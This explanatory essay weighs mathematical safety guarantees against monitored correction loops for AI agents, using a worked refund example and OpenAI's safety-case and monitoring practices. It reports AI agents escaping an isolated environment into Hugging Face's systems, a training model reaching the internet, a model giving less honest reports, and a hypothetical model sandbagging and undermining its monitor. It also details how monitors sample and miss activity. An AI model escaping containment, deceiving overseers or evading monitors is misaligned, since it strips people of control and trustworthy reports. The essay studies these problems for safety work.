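The paper ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Tests that fill templates with random values, like the school mathematics questions described earlier, are at level 3. A level 9 verifier gives an upper limit on the probability of failure that is certain to hold within the world model. Such guarantees also make oversight easier, because a regulator can challenge each written assumption. Developers have to repeat tests for every new model, but once a specification and the tools to verify it exist, checking the next AI system should cost much less.

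### The guarantee programme by 2026

Dalrymple also directed a £59 million research programme with this aim, described in *Safeguarded AI* by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its goals in 2024 were to show AI working in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

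Both aims have since narrowed. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme had stopped a competition for teams to train specialised AI because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on systems that control physical processes. In May 2026 Dalrymple's successor as director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million into tools that AI agents can use to produce verified software, and it will focus on cybersecurity first. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a firewall with a proof of correctness.

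There is a good precedent for that in an earlier American military research programme, where verified components such as the operating-system kernel seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers, even aboard a helicopter. But the effort needed to prove software correct has historically grown steeply with its size, and Ammann is betting that AI will change this.

A verified firewall does not guarantee that the language model behind it gives good answers, but it would still be valuable to a deployer who relies on such software to enforce rules. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann considers it an open question how fast its methods will spread beyond cybersecurity.

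### The case for closed loops

Engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts. In 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to do this for computing machines, by carrying every signal on many lines and repeatedly restoring the majority value. This works if each part fails rarely enough. The internet uses a simpler method, which doesn't require cables that never lose data. The receiving computer acknowledges each packet of data, and the sender resends any packet for which it gets no acknowledgement. If 1% of packets are lost independently, five attempts to send a packet will all fail only once in 10 billion times.

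Language models make mistakes that are harder to recognise than a missing packet, but supporters of closed loops can make an argument that applies to them too:

1. Nobody can list every way in which a capable agent might fail, so any specification or set of tests will have gaps.
2. Supervised use on real tasks reveals some of the failures in those gaps.
3. Each failure found can become a new test, rule or monitor.
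4. Therefore a system that people keep using and correcting can become more reliable at its actual work, even without a complete specification.

OpenAI reached a similar view after trying out a model built to work on tasks for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed failures that earlier evaluations had missed. The company paused access, designed new evaluations based on the failures, improved the model's training, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access. A specification that permitted only listed actions might have blocked some failures, but it would also have prevented much of the open-ended work the model was for.

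A correction loop also has to be fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a sign of trouble. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious breach is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers.

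OpenAI tested its newer monitoring by replaying the records of the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the designers already knew about the incident. A September incident, in which a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error, was a better test. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, and that a central control can now stop a research workload's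 output within 35 seconds of an order.

Eighteen minutes is quick for a human organisation, but an agent that makes one tool call a second would make 1,080 calls in that time.

### A proof covers the model of the world

Critics of guarantees object that a proof holds in the world model, and the real world may differ from it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to quantify this. If the world model has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a system with a proof of safety over $n$ steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

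$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

An error probability $\epsilon$ of 1 in 10,000 per step guarantees only about 90% reliability over 1,000 steps. To guarantee 99.999% over the same number of steps, the developer would need an $\epsilon$ of about 1 in 100 million. For most of the world, finding out how often the world model is wrong requires observation, so the developer still has to measure rare events, which is difficult.

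Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee but keeps it from being overstated. They also reply that the model can avoid predicting people by allowing for a range of things they might do. The refund limit works this way, since the proof holds whatever the customer writes. But a model that doesn't predict people can't support claims that depend on how they react, such as that no customer will misunderstand a reply.

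They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out dangerous plans, the world must be regular enough to model, so an adequate world model should be possible. This argument is less convincing because the AI's knowledge may be spread through its weights in a form that nobody can audit, and because a guarantee has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is right, but an explicit assumption can still be false without anyone noticing. The paper therefore recommends monitoring the system while it runs for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. A self-driving car, for example, needs a backup because it can't simply switch off its controller on the road. So the guarantee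 approach, as its supporters describe it, includes a closed loop.

### A loop needs failures it can learn from

Supporters of guarantees can object that correction works only when somebody notices the failure, it happens often enough to study, and it leaves time for repair. A customer who receives a wrong explanation of the returns policy may believe it and never complain. Engineers cannot learn from a failure expected once in a billion hours until it happens, and if it is catastrophic, they may not get a chance to fix the cause.

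Near misses partly answer this objection. The agent that reached the internet in September did so during training, while staff could still stop it, and OpenAI learned about a hole in its defences. Blocked attempts and faults in trial runs are far more common than disasters. A company can also limit early damage by starting with a few users. But near misses help only if the disaster would have the same causes, and nobody can be sure of that in advance.

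Models may also become harder to monitor as they improve. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found this. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release, gave less honest reports, which would have weakened any loop that relied on them even if the model had not made mistakes more often.

### What decides between them

A deployer can prove that a system meets a requirement only if they can state the requirement exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. The deployer could substitute something easier to measure, such as the absence of certain phrases, but a system optimised for the substitute may satisfy it and still give harmful advice.

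When correct behaviour can't be defined exactly for the model, it can sometimes be defined for the whole system. Engineers can define a collision, even though nobody can define exactly when a car's camera software has recognised a pedestrian correctly. Similarly, the shop can specify exactly how much money may leave the account without defining when its assistant has understood a request for money.

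When a requirement is this exact and every relevant fact is on record, a program can detect each violation. If the program runs before the action and blocks violations, the closed loop and the enforced rule are the same thing. For vaguer requirements, the shop has only imperfect detectors, and the harm from each missed violation depends on how easily the action can be reversed.

The case for a guarantee is stronger when users are hostile, because closed-loop correction often lets a new attack succeed at least once before anyone can learn from it.

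Fast change affects both approaches. A proof about the payment monitor still holds if the shop changes the model or the prompt, but not if it adds a tool that moves money by another route. A loop can adapt to changes that nobody foresaw, but a rare failure may not show up before the system changes again. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This would suit the shop if it updates its tools every few months.

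### A million refund requests

Suppose the shop's agent handles a million refund requests a year. It must never pay more than $50 without a manager's approval, and it must explain the returns policy correctly each time. The figures below are illustrative:

- In 50,000 of the requests, the customer wants more than $50 and no manager has approved it. With the limit stated in its prompt, the agent pays anyway in 2% of these cases.
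- With the policy in its context, the agent explains it wrongly in 1% of all requests.

The prompt alone therefore leaves 1,000 excessive refunds and 10,000 wrong explanations a year.

An enforced rule in the payment system reduces the excessive refunds to zero, provided the code is right and no other tool pays out money. Code reduces the wrong explanations by less. A program could calculate each customer's return deadline from the order record and insert it into the reply. If 4,000 of the wrong explanations concern deadlines, and the agent's own wording never contradicts the inserted date, 6,000 wrong explanations remain.

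To get a statistical bound, the shop checks 3,000 randomly chosen requests for an unapproved refund above $50 and finds 60 excessive payments. It also checks 3,000 explanations drawn from all requests and finds 30 wrong ones. These checks don't prevent errors, but the shop can conclude, with 95% confidence in each case, that the true rate is below about 2.5% for excessive payments and 1.36% for wrong explanations.

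In a closed loop, a program compares each day's payments with the approvals on record. It finds all 1,000 excessive refunds, and the shop recovers the money in 70% of cases. For the explanations, a second model with the policy text checks every reply before it goes out. It flags 80% of the wrong explanations and 3% of the right ones, and staff correct every error among the flagged replies. That leaves 2,000 wrong explanations and requires 37,700 staff reviews, or about 1,260 hours at two minutes each.

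| Approach | Refunds above the limit, per year | Wrong explanations sent, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Prompt and enforced rule | 0 | 6,000 |
| Prompt and statistical bound | 1,000, known to be below about 1,240 | 10,000, known to be below about 13,600 |
| Prompt and closed loop | 1,000, of which 300 never recovered | 2,000 |
| Prompt, enforced rule and closed loop | 0 | 1,200 |

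The last row assumes that the checking model catches the remaining errors as reliably as it caught the deadline errors. It may well do worse, since a wrong date is easy to spot by comparing it with the policy.

Now suppose fraudsters find a message that gets the agent to pay too much half the time, and they send it 10,000 times. With only the prompt, the shop makes 5,000 more excessive payments, and the statistical bound no longer applies. The daily comparison finds these payments, but fraudsters are much less likely than ordinary customers to return the money. With the enforced rule, the shop still makes no excessive payments.

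Even with the rule in place, the daily comparison is worth keeping because it can reveal payments that bypass the monitor. If the bank reports more money going out than the monitor approved, some other route exists, perhaps a gift-card tool that a colleague added last week. The comparison shows within a day that the shop's world model was wrong. The shop can then suspend automatic refunds and send every request to staff until somebody finds the gap.

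### Safety cases

The shop now has code reviews, samples, detector results and assumptions, and a manager has to decide whether this is enough to switch the agent on. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Other safety-critical industries have long relied on safety cases (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that companies developing the most capable models use them to explain why their systems are safe enough to build or release. Its definition of a developer excludes firms that build products on those models, but a shop can use the same method.

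The shop's case would start from the claim that the agent's mistakes will cost customers and the shop no more than a stated amount. One part would cover the refund limit, supported by the monitor's code, tests or a proof of that code, and a complete list of the tools that can move money. Another part would cover the agent's explanations, supported by a statistical bound, the measured performance of the checking model, and the procedure for correcting errors. Separating the two parts makes it harder to present a proof about payments as a reason to trust what the agent tells customers.

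On 28 September 2026, OpenAI applied the idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines don't cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By 18 November, OpenAI had listed safety cases among its new processes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and described a safety review before each stage from research to public release.

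In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought that fully implementing the September guidelines would put developers far ahead of present practice, but doubted whether even that would be enough. Much depends on the monitoring, which the guidelines say should be live and have high recall. They also ask for an alert system that can reach a person on call and automatically pause a run, and for transcripts that nobody can alter.

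A safety case can use a monitor's high recall as evidence only if it estimates how many errors the monitor misses. The shop could have its staff read a random 5% of the replies that the checking model passed. In the combined system from the example, this sample would contain about 60 of the 1,200 wrong explanations, enough to estimate the total to within about 13%. Reading it would take about 1,600 hours, more than the staff spend on the flagged replies. A 1% sample would take about 320 hours but contain only about 12 errors, and the estimate could easily be off by 30%.

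OpenAI similarly screens much of its models' activity with a first layer of simple classifiers and sends a random 5% of what passes to further review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The next reviewer is also an AI model, so the sample reveals only the misses that this model can recognise. All activity from frontier training runs skips the first layer and goes straight to the reviewing model. For those runs, a safety case needs separate evidence about what the reviewing model misses, such as a sample that people read.

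The case must also compare how long the loop takes with how quickly harm can occur. The 18 minutes it took in the September incident would be fast enough for an attack that takes 30 hours but far too slow for a payment that clears in seconds. The case must also show which activity goes unmonitored and what happens if nobody responds to an alert.

Another difficulty arises only with capable models. Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model that might be able to deliberately underperform on tests and undermine its own monitoring. A monitor's high recall on such a model's ordinary mistakes is poor evidence that it would catch concealed ones. The developers would need tests in which a model tries to get harmful actions past the monitor, and some reason to believe that the model was trying its best.
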